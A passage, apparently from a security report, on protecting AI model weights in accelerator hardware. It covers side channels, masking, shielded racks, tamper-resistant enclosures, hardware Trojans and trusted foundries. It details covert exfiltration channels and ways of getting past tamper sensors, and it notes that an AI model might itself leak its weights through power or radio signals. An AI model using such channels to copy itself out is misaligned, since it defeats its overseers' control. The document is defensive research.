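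The key that encrypts the stored weights is far more valuable to an attacker than a session key, which unlocks only the traffic the attacker recorded during that session. A laboratory can limit the damage by changing keys often and using the key for the stored weights as rarely as possible.

The 250-year figure is less reliable than it looks because it assumes a single accelerator, a full-sized copy of the weights and a passive attacker.

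| Assumption | Time to obtain the model |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, 1,000 bits a second, one terabyte | 250 years |
| The same, with half as many bits per weight | 127 years |
| 72 accelerators, each leaking a different part | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 accelerators, each leaking a different part | 3 months |
| Malicious code sending 2 million bits a second from one accelerator | 46 days |

Measuring many accelerators shortens the time needed to read the weights in proportion, but only if the attacker can get a separate signal from each. That could require a thousand hidden probes or one very capable receiver. If the model is spread over several accelerators, each probe would at least pick up different weights.

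Compression makes less difference. An eavesdropper can't make the chip compress the weights before using them, but may need only approximate values, since models often work tolerably well with four bits per weight.

Malicious code on the accelerator raises the risk much more. A program that can read the weights could encode them by alternating heavy and light work, and a receiver could detect the resulting changes in power use or emissions. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might itself send information this way.

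The limit on such a transmission is B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where B is the range of frequencies the receiver covers and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The receiver in *Kraken* covered 2 MHz. If the signal and noise were equally strong, the limit would be 2 million bits a second, as in the last row of the table. If the noise were a hundred times stronger, the limit would be about 29,000 bits a second, and sending the model would take almost nine years. Real code would probably fall well short of these limits. Even so, the 250-year estimate is no longer reassuring if an attacker can run a program next to the weights.

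One of the main protections in the draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is a hardware cap on the data rate out of the area where the weights are. The cap is meant to make copying a whole model take too long even if nobody noticed, but the draft does not yet set the rate. Data sent through power or radio would bypass the network and therefore the cap, so the laboratory would have to limit it to a similarly low rate by other means. The draft also requires accelerators to run only signed programs, which would help keep out the malicious code that sends the data.

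### Defences inside the chip

Accelerators already have much of a constant-time design, in which every operation takes the same time whatever the data. To complete it, a designer would have to give up shortcuts such as skipping zeros. The clock may also leak information, because GPUs adjust their clock speed to their workload. The RTX 4090 in *Kraken* ran faster when it processed a larger batch. If the adjustment depends on power use, and power use depends on the data, timing may too. Fixing the clock at one speed would prevent this but reduce performance somewhat.

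A designer can also add noise, for example with circuits that switch at random. The number of traces an attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the noise power, so making the attack take a hundred times longer requires about a hundred times as much noise power. Generating that noise uses electricity and space on the chip, and a patient attacker can compensate by recording for longer.

Shuffling makes the accelerator do its multiplications in a random order. The chip's existing activity then hides the weights better, because the attacker no longer knows when a given weight is in use. If there are 100 possible moments, the correlation at any one of them falls about a hundredfold and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces. The attacker can reduce that to about 100 times as many by adding up the signal from all 100 moments. *BarraCUDA* recommends shuffling but notes that it slows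 the calculation. Shuffling would also be a poor fit for tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers in a fixed arrangement.

Masking has a firmer mathematical basis. The chip splits each secret into random pieces, called shares, and never handles the secret itself. To hide the number 77 in 8-bit arithmetic, which returns to zero after 255, the chip might choose 200 at random as the first share. The second share is then 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, and 333 − 256 = 77. Either share alone could be any number from 0 to 255 and reveals nothing about the secret.

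Masking of order d uses d + 1 shares, and any d of them reveal nothing. An attacker has to combine the leakage from all the shares, which also combines their noise. When the noise is strong, each extra share multiplies the number of traces needed by roughly the ratio of noise to signal. Masking is therefore far more efficient than adding noise alone, provided the circuit never accidentally combines the shares.

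The cost depends on the operation. The chip can add two masked numbers by adding their shares separately, so the work grows in line with the number of shares. Multiplication is harder, because every share of one number has to meet every share of the other:

(a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁

Masking turns one multiplication into four with two shares, nine with three, and (d + 1)² with d + 1 shares. The chip also needs fresh random numbers to combine the results safely. Masking the keys is still practical because AES has relatively few of these multiplications and an encryption engine takes up a small part of an accelerator.

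A neural network's computation consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights. First-order masking splits each weight into two shares, which doubles the number of multiplications. The chip also has to split the inputs to every layer after the first, because they depend on earlier weights and can reveal them, and this doubles the number again. An accelerator would then run at about a quarter of its speed, or need about four times as many multipliers. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which takes extra work under masking because neither share alone shows whether the number is negative.

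Masking works poorly with floating-point numbers, which most large models use. These numbers work like scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The integer example worked because the arithmetic was exact and the random share could be anything in the range with equal probability, but floating-point arithmetic rounds its results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around one million are 4,096 apart, so hiding a weight of 0.5 behind a random share of that size would lose the weight to rounding. A random share close to the size of the weight would preserve more of it but would also reveal roughly how large it is. The chip could instead mask the individual bits, but then even addition takes much more computation, because the chip has to compare the exponents, shift the digits and round the result without exposing any of them.

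Integer arithmetic would make masking easier, and some models can run on it with little loss of quality. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a proposal for retrofitting side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, cites an accelerator by Maji, Banerjee and colleagues that uses a form of masking. A company selling small devices might accept the loss of speed, but a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on accelerators would be much less willing to lose three-quarters of their output, especially if it could put a metal box around them instead.

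### Shielding the rack

The draft SL5 standard requires such a box. Systems that process the most sensitive models must sit in shielded racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, a figure taken from a US National Security Agency (NSA) specification. A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so this is equivalent to moving the receiver from one metre away to 100 kilometres.

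If the receiver's own noise limits the attacker, the shield means correlation analysis would need ten billion times as many traces. An attack that took 300,000 traces would take 3 quadrillion, or about 95 years at a million traces a second. The shield also cuts the rate of deliberate signalling. In the earlier example with equal signal and noise, the limit drops from 2 million bits a second to about one bit an hour. At that rate, leaking the model would take hundreds of millions of years, but malicious code could leak a 256-bit key in about ten days. A laboratory that fears such code would still need to keep it away from the keys.

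A server rack can't be a completely sealed metal box, because it needs power, network connections, a door and a way to remove a great deal of heat. An opening blocks radio waves well only if it is much narrower than half a wavelength (1.5 centimetres at 10 GHz), so air has to pass through a mesh of narrow channels. Cables can carry signals out, so they need filters or have to be optical fibre. Slow changes in power use can travel along the supply line at frequencies below 1 kHz, where the 100-decibel figure does not apply. The standard separately calls for power conditioning in the building to prevent anyone from analysing the supply.

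Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether a lower specification would be enough because the building is also shielded. This question is harder for a private company to answer than for a government, because some official limits on emissions are classified.

Shielding also protects only against attackers outside it, so it doesn't stop software from reading the accelerator's own power sensors. A technician who leaves a probe inside the rack has roughly the access that the researchers had to their Jetson boards, and someone who takes an accelerator home has all of that access.

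## Can an accelerator be protected from an attacker who holds it?

An accelerator loses its model weights soon after a thief unplugs it, because its HBM is a type of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which loses its contents some seconds after the power goes off. The identity key in the chip's fuses survives, though, and a thief who extracted it could pose as a genuine GPU and request the weights. Someone who attacks the chip while it is running could try to extract the weights directly. The hardware therefore has to protect a permanent key of a few dozen bytes as well as many gigabytes of temporarily stored weights. Engineers have decades of experience protecting such keys, but very little protecting weights.

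### Inside a failure-analysis laboratory

Chipmakers use failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips break, and an attacker can use the same instruments. The attacker first opens the package to expose the silicon. Photographing the circuit layer by layer destroys the chip, but it reveals the design and sometimes the contents of permanent memory.

If a secret exists only while the chip runs, an attacker has to extract it from a running chip. Older chips had wires large enough to touch with a fine needle, but the wires on a modern chip are far smaller and lie under many other layers, so a laboratory may go in from the back instead. Silicon lets infrared light through, and a transistor reflects a laser beam slightly differently depending on its voltage, so the laboratory can read the ones and zeros from the reflection as they change. A focused ion beam can also edit the circuit by cutting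 or adding wires, for example to disconnect an alarm. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the smallest features of current accelerators, though a state may own better ones.

Fault injection uses a laser or the supply voltage to disturb a chip without altering its circuit. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the most common form in *Part II* of a series on security hardware for accelerators. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip just as it checks the signature. Designers can make the chip repeat the check several times and compare the results, which forces the attacker to succeed every time.

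Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that a state with such a laboratory can realistically edit, probe and reverse-engineer individual chips, but not thousands, because each chip needs its own skilled work. That limit helps a treaty inspector somewhat, but it does very little for an AI developer if an attacker could steal its model weights from one chip.

### How IBM's modules keep a key secret

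Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, small computers that sit in strong metal cases and erase the keys if anyone breaks in. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how attackers and designers improved in response to each other.

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Opening the lid | Switches that cut the power to the key memory |
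| Cutting through the case | Light sensors and tilt switches |
| Disabling the sensors during a maintenance visit | Sensors and keys sealed in solid resin, with batteries and other serviceable parts outside |
| Scraping the resin away | Loops of fine wire in the resin, which erase the keys if they break |
| Wearing the resin down slowly and bypassing the wires | A printed mesh that is hard to tell from the resin around it |
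| Freezing the memory so that it keeps its contents | Temperature alarms |

The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, combined most of these defences. Its mesh was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. The mesh was buried in a chemically similar material so that an attacker cutting into it would struggle to find the conductors. Inside the mesh, a solid aluminium shield blocked emissions, and a filter kept signals from leaving through the power supply. A battery keeps the alarm and key memory of such a module working when it is unplugged.

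Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never found a way to defeat its hardware. But they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the 4758's banking software leak keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. An accelerator in a perfect enclosure could fail in the same way.

The US government grades such modules under FIPS 140, a standard now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. It has four levels, and the 4758 was the first commercial product to reach Level 4, the highest. According to Anderson, experts could often easily break devices rated Level 3 under the earlier versions. Petrie and Aarne found only four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least Level 3 for the encryptors that link its sites,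 which seems low for this adversary. It compensates by using two encryptors from different suppliers in series and keeping them in guarded areas.

Even Level 4 does not guarantee protection against a top-priority state operation. IBM designed the 4758 to stop "funded organizations", IBM's highest class of attacker, but Anderson notes that this class now includes commercial competitors and some university teams. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

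### Keys without a battery

Batteries wear out, and an armed alarm can go off in transit, where aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C. Some modules that Anderson's team bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery by computing a key from tiny, random differences between manufactured objects. In an enclosure, that object can be the mesh, because no two meshes have quite the same electrical properties. The device measures its mesh at power-up and derives a key that it never has to store. Drilling a hole in the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key. One published cover of this kind encloses several chips on a circuit board, checks itself at power-up and keeps protecting them while the device runs.

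Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key may take seconds, but an alarm has to respond within milliseconds, so a running device still needs an active sensor. They also note that the key passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and a laser could read it there. The enclosure therefore has to prevent anyone from reaching those circuits without first damaging the mesh.

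### Heat, wires and repairs

A key module holds a few secrets, uses little power and exchanges fairly short messages with its host, so a designer can bury it in resin. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the designer puts a sensing mesh between the chip and its cooling plate, all that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

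where P is the heat, t the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. For a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick over 16 square centimetres of silicon, with a typical conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the difference would be 250°C. No chip could run like that. A film a tenth as thick would still add 25°C.

The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure, but then the coolant has to pass in and out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside, which transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor to detect any change in the foam's shape. Both ideas still need development, and neither has the 4758's record of surviving attack.

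Data connections through the enclosure are also hard to protect. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs. IBM could filter high frequencies out of a power cable, but a fast data link needs high frequencies to carry its data, so the chip has to encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's links to other GPUs would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

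A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, keeps most of those links inside and can have a standard shape. It also contains more parts that can fail. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have at most about one hardware interruption a month. A restart fixes some of these, but a rack that nobody may open would need spare GPUs inside it. One breach would also expose every accelerator in the rack.

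False alarms also become expensive. If a bank's module erases its keys by mistake, the bank's staff can reload them. But if the alarm permanently disables the chip, and one accelerator in 10,000 has a false alarm each day, a cluster of 100,000 loses ten a day. The designer can make the sensors less sensitive, but that makes attacks easier.

### Can erasure outrun the attacker?

A module can overwrite a 32-byte key almost instantly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move about 3 terabytes a second, so overwriting all of it takes at least 27 milliseconds. At 700 watts, that requires about 19 joules, which a modest set of capacitors could supply if the attacker cut the power. A drill moving at 10 centimetres a second would advance less than 3 millimetres in that time, so on these figures the module could finish erasing the memory before the drill reached it.

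Wiping the HBM requires a working compute die, working memory controllers and a clock. An attacker who stops any of these at the moment of entry leaves the weights in memory. Cutting the power does not erase them immediately, because DRAM keeps its contents for several seconds, or longer if it is cold. An attacker could use a liquid-cooled accelerator's coolant pipe to chill the chip, so the alarm would have to detect a sudden drop in temperature.

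Encrypting the HBM would make the race much easier to win, because the chip would then only need to erase the key. The weights still on the compute die, at most tens of megabytes, would be a tiny part of a terabyte model. *CloakLM* gave speed as the reason Nvidia leaves this memory unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of the cost for an H100:

3 × 10¹² bytes a second × 75 operations a byte ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 11%

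The H100's multipliers are not suited to encryption, so the result is only a guide to the power and chip area that dedicated circuits would need. Even so, 11% is far less than the three-quarters of an accelerator's output that masking would take up. The encryption engine would also be a side-channel target, since it would use its key up to about 190 billion times a second.

Erasure may also be incomplete. Anderson describes a security module that had held the same keys for years, which left a lasting imprint on its memory. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the key bits reappeared. Erasure also never starts if the sensor doesn't detect the intrusion. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a live, battery-powered chip without breaking the circuit formed by the protective wires in its resin. A patient state would probably do better to avoid triggering the sensor than to try to extract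 the secrets before they are erased.

Some designers would rather destroy the chip than erase its keys. This has an advantage when a key is stored in fuses, which a chip cannot wipe like ordinary memory. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference, reported tests of small explosive charges on an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Some arrangements pulverised the chip, while others left it intact or only knocked it loose. The talk left two tasks for future work, connecting the charge to a tamper sensor and designing a container that people could ship and handle without a licence. Data centres would also have to justify explosives in every server to their insurers and maintenance staff.

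### An enclosure built to enforce rules

The most detailed public design for accelerators comes from work on AI treaties. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let an accelerator's owner prove facts about its use, such as how much computing went into a training run, without revealing the model. A small guarantee processor would check the accelerator's activity, and a secure enclosure would stop the owner from tampering. The design therefore mainly guards against the owner, though Petrie and Aarne also consider outsiders who want to steal model weights.

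In their preferred version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that the processor can read. The processor can encrypt outgoing data and decide which other accelerators may decrypt it, without anyone needing to trust the accelerator's internal workings. The network card is a promising place for the guarantee processor because a third party can replace that card without redesigning the GPU.

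Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that combines a mesh with sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature. Several sensors could each trigger the response independently, so an attacker could not disable the alarm at a single point. When triggered, the device would erase any secrets it needs to protect. If the goal is to stop an owner from using the accelerator outside the rules, the device would disable it permanently, for instance by sending a damaging voltage through it or by changing thousands of one-time switches in the circuit.

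Building the system into the chip would give the best protection but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones, or roughly four to eight years altogether. They think a retrofitted enclosure that only shows tampering could be ready in one to three years. They treat an enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state as a possible separate project.

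### Ten thousand locks

Petrie proposes a defence that does not depend on a barrier around the chip. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the compute die, would each control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. It generates a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits, and the function stops when the allowance runs out.

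A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. A voltage glitch that works on one block may fail on the next, and editing thousands of circuits with an ion beam would take a very long time. The main design also stores no secret for a probe to read, because checking a signature requires only a public key.

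Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors will be tight once designers add glitch detectors, constant-time arithmetic and masking. This is a fair criticism, but masking matters mainly for Petrie's alternative blocks, which do store secrets, and even blocks ten times larger would take up only about 5% of the chip's transistors. A design mistake or a stolen signing key would be more damaging because it could open every lock of the same type, so Petrie recommends several designs with different kinds of cryptography.

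The blocks would do little to protect weights. They stop a thief from using a stolen accelerator, but they do not encrypt its memory or hide the data on its wires. A thief who copied the weights from it could run them on other chips. Petrie suggests that later versions might license a chip to run only particular weights, but this would not stop copied weights from running on chips without that restriction. The blocks would also create a small new way to leak data, because a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers with each licence request. If malicious circuitry could replace those numbers with encryption keys, each request could carry about 300 keys.

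### What anyone has built

Petrie's blocks exist only as a design, and Ansari classifies on-chip enforcement as a mechanism without a working prototype. The flexHEG work has produced a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but it tests the monitoring, not the enclosure. PL Network, a directory of technology projects, lists a team that says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The company was seeking an engineer to design and prototype the hardware, so the product may have been at an early stage.

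These claims lack the evidence that made the 4758 convincing, a published attack by an independent laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

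### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips. It does not need to be tamper-proof against states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating on nuclear agreements but cannot physically prevent it.

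This works for a treaty because a state would have to alter many accelerators to gain much. If it alters a fraction f of them and inspectors examine n at random, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors examine 300, there is a 95% chance that they examine at least one altered chip. They therefore don't have to prevent every alteration, but they must be able to recognise an altered chip, and simple seals are poor at revealing tampering. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an engineer's account of protecting a handheld device, warns that an attacker can duplicate and replace a warranty sticker, even a holographic one. Seals with random physical features, which an inspector can measure and compare with a record, are harder to copy. Petrie and Aarne add that combining cameras with several kinds of seal would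 make it difficult to tamper unnoticed with a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

Treaty checks may not have to rely on the accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can later check whether the declared work accounts for it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system built from off-the-shelf parts, with guards and inspections to ensure that nobody has miswired them. A few low-power devices at the edge of a building are much easier to enclose than thousands of hot accelerators.

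Weight theft is different because the thief may need only one device. If a state alters one accelerator in 100,000, the same 300 inspections have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Finding it after the theft would not help much, since nobody can recall a copied file. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted.

Evidence of tampering can still prevent a theft if someone finds it before the weights are loaded. An operator who finds a broken seal on a new accelerator can refuse to load a model onto it, and a manufacturer who learns that someone has opened a chip can revoke its certificate. For accelerators already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest a frequent "all OK" signal and an investigation whenever one is missing. A laboratory could stop sending keys and weights to an accelerator within seconds of a missing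 signal, but it would have to assume that the attacker already had whatever was in the accelerator's memory.

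## Could a state alter the chip before it is delivered?

A tamper alarm protects an accelerator only after someone has armed it. A state that has access to the chip earlier, during design, manufacture or shipping, can put a hardware Trojan inside the area that the alarm will later protect.

### From circuit blocks to shipping crates

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Chips that one success affects |
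|---|---|---|
| Outside circuit blocks | An engineer at the supplier, or control of its files | Every chip that uses the block, sometimes from several companies |
| Design software | A way into the vendor, or a doctored copy at one design company | Potentially every chip designed with it |
| Insiders at the design company | One engineer whose change survives review | Every chip of that model |
| Foundry | The layout file, or the masks that carry the circuit pattern | Every chip printed from the altered masks |
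| Packaging | Control of a component or a production line | A batch or a production run |
| Firmware | The manufacturer's signing key, or someone who can get malicious code signed | Every chip that installs the update |
| Shipping | A few hours alone with a crate | The chips in that crate |

Tampering earlier in production reaches more chips but gives the attacker less control over who receives them. A Trojan in the masks goes to every customer, and any of them might discover it by accident, so it needs a trigger that only the attacker is likely to set off. An attacker who intercepts a shipment to one laboratory may reach only a few dozen accelerators, but that is enough to steal from a chosen target. A state that wants to disable a rival's whole fleet would do better to tamper at the design company or the foundry.

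Automated checks during design can miss a Trojan. Engineers build most of a chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, which come in a library from the foundry or a specialist firm. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes Trojans inside these cells. The connections between cells stay as the designer specified, so a tool that checks only the connections finds nothing wrong. Trojans that change the connections can also go undetected in a large design. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, planted Trojan-like changes in circuits of realistic size, and the machine-learning detectors they tried missed them.

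An attacker at the foundry has less information than one at the design company. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that the foundry receives only a file of geometric shapes, with no names or explanations. The attacker can't enlarge the chip or move its parts, and has to work out which wires matter. But standard verification software can turn the shapes back into a list of connected gates, and in a typical layout the working cells take up only 60% to 70% of the area, which leaves room for additions.

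A state could alter the chip without the foundry's cooperation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. A single employee with access to the design files could do this, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry, and normal production would then print the altered design. If the whole foundry is hostile and can change anything, Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence.

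A packaging plant would struggle to change the compute die, but it could substitute another component. The bottom layer of an HBM stack is a logic chip that handles the data going in and out, including any unencrypted weights, so it would be an attractive target. An attacker might also leave the hardware alone and copy the identity keys as the manufacturer installs them, which would avoid the need to break open a GPU to extract one. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) lists compromised assembly, keying and provisioning among the threats to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture.

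Malicious firmware can reach chips years after delivery, but a manufacturer that discovers it can replace it. Nobody can patch a circuit.

### Trojans that researchers have built

Some published Trojans add no circuitry. Chipmakers form transistors by doping silicon, or adding traces of other elements so that a region carries current by positive or negative charges. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper) describes swapping the two types of doping at a few points. This holds a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1 without moving any wires.

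They applied the method to a random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number, r, by encrypting one secret 128-bit value, c, with another, K:

r = AES_K(c)

Normally, an outsider trying to predict r faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The Trojan fixes all of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker has chosen, which leaves only 2ⁿ. If n is 32, a computer can quickly search all 4 billion or so. The output still passed the US standards institute's statistical tests for random numbers, because AES scrambles even very similar inputs.

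Intel's design also tests itself at power-up by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. The attacker can simulate this test beforehand and keep trying frozen values until the checksum matches, which takes about 2 billion attempts on average. The Trojan changes four transistors in each of 224 one-bit memories, or 896 of the billions of transistors on a modern chip.

If an accelerator created its session keys with such a generator, the attacker could record its encrypted traffic and guess the keys. Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in an AES circuit with built-in masking. The circuit's power use then revealed the key to anyone who knew what pattern to look for, while the ordinary side-channel attacks they tried worked no better than before. The evidence for both Trojans comes from layouts and simulations.

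Yang and colleagues manufactured a processor with a hidden backdoor. They took an open-source design and added a capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, and a few transistors, all in roughly the space of one standard cell. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away if the wire stops switching. They chose the wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs rarely divide by zero, but an attacker's program can do it hundreds of times in a row and fill the capacitor. The full capacitor flips the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system, which gives the attacker's program control of the processor.

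The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip, and a varied set of test programs never triggered it. A version built from ordinary digital logic needed 91 cells. On a GPU, a similar Trojan might open the firewall around protected memory. The attacker would still need to run the triggering program, which would be difficult in a laboratory whose accelerators accept only signed code. Yang and colleagues expected other kinds of trigger to work but did not test them.

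Dorschel and colleagues designed a similar backdoor for another open-source processor only by swapping cells for look-alikes with the opposite logic. They studied cell libraries from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and the 28-nanometre library had the most look-alikes. This trend is discouraging for accelerators, which use much finer processes that the study did not cover.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan designed to steal weights directly. Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern of tones that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The Trojan takes one byte of the weights from memory and encodes its eight bits in eight of the tones, weakening a tone by 15% to represent a 1. The intended receiver works as well as before, but an eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range can read the byte.

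The channel carries about 3,105 bytes a second. With a strong signal, copying the largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image-recognition network, would take just under two hours. With a weak signal, the eavesdropper would need up to nine copies to correct the errors. At 3,105 bytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take about ten years to copy, but a 32-byte key would take a hundredth of a second.

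This demonstrated the radio channel more than a complete attack. The team used programmable radio boards, which had no room for an accelerator, and supplied the weights from outside. A data-centre GPU has no radio, so a Trojan there would have to hide its message in network traffic, which the operator can restrict, or in the chip's power use and emissions, which a shielded rack would weaken. Unlike malicious code, a Trojan is a circuit, so a rule that accelerators run only signed programs doesn't stop it.

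### What states are known to have done

The best-documented tampering happened in transit. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how staff intercepted servers and network equipment on the way to foreign targets, installed implants that would send signals back to the agency, and repackaged the equipment for delivery. An accompanying photograph showed people opening a Cisco box. The implants were added to finished equipment, and the document did not describe any change to the silicon.

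Criminals have also got fake parts into sensitive supply chains. Becker and colleagues mention VisionTech, a chip broker charged in 2010 with selling counterfeits, many of them meant for systems such as F-16 radar and the brakes of high-speed trains. The motive was apparently money, but a spy could have used the same route.

The case of the ProASIC3, an American-designed FPGA with military customers, is much less clear. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that a secret key unlocked undocumented functions in the chip, which they called a deliberate backdoor. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied this and said the chip had only an internal facility for factory testing, which the company disabled before shipping. If Skorobogatov and Woods were right, the backdoor was part of the original design, although some early press coverage blamed China. An attacker who found the key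 could use those functions whatever the designers had intended.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during assembly, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an outside firm that tested boards for Supermicro found nothing malicious. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Even if the story is true, it describes tampering with circuit boards during assembly, not with chips at a foundry.

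No one has publicly confirmed a Trojan inserted at a foundry. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there had been no reports of hardware Trojans in practice, and for foundries that still appears to be true. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exists, because even a suspected Trojan is difficult to prove. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes suspicions that some processors contained deliberately weakened random-number generators as still "a conspiracy-theory story". A victim that found a Trojan might also keep quiet.

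It is also usually easier and cheaper for a state to steal a password or recruit an employee than to alter a chip years before anyone installs it. If laboratories prevented such attacks, an attacker with a billion dollars and several years would have more reason to tamper with chips at the foundry.

### Trusted factories

The US government has tried to reduce the risk by controlling the factory. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the NSA began buying sensitive chips from IBM's American plants under the Trusted Foundry programme, which relies on vetted staff and controlled handling. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's plants in 2015, and in 2018 it stopped developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use TSMC's 4-nanometre processes, which are several generations ahead, so an accelerator made by GlobalFoundries would do much less work for the same electricity.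 That matters less for a military chip that stays in service for decades, but it would rule out GlobalFoundries for a company competing to train the largest models.

The Secure Enclave programme is meant to provide newer technology. Under it, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in September 2024 to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for government use. Intel's plants could plausibly make a hardened accelerator, but Nvidia would have to redo the physical design for Intel's process, and the programme serves government orders, which are tiny compared with the GPU market.

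Even a trusted foundry will manufacture a Trojan if the layout file contains one, for example from a third-party circuit block or a compromised design tool. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) therefore defines three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips and the steps needed to reach them. NSA added a threat catalogue and first-level guidance for application-specific chips in August 2026, according to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. A defence programme can require these steps for a chip it commissions, but a laboratory that buys Nvidia's standard product would have to persuade Nvidia to take them.

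Most advanced accelerators still come from Taiwan. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona plant in October 2025. Neither company publishes accelerator output by site, but Arizona's share is probably small. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process that TSMC did not plan to run in Arizona until 2027, and the first Blackwell wafers made there had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

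Making the chips in Arizona would make it easier for the US government to vet staff and inspect the plant. That would not protect the layout file before it reached the plant, and the memory would still come from other factories.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

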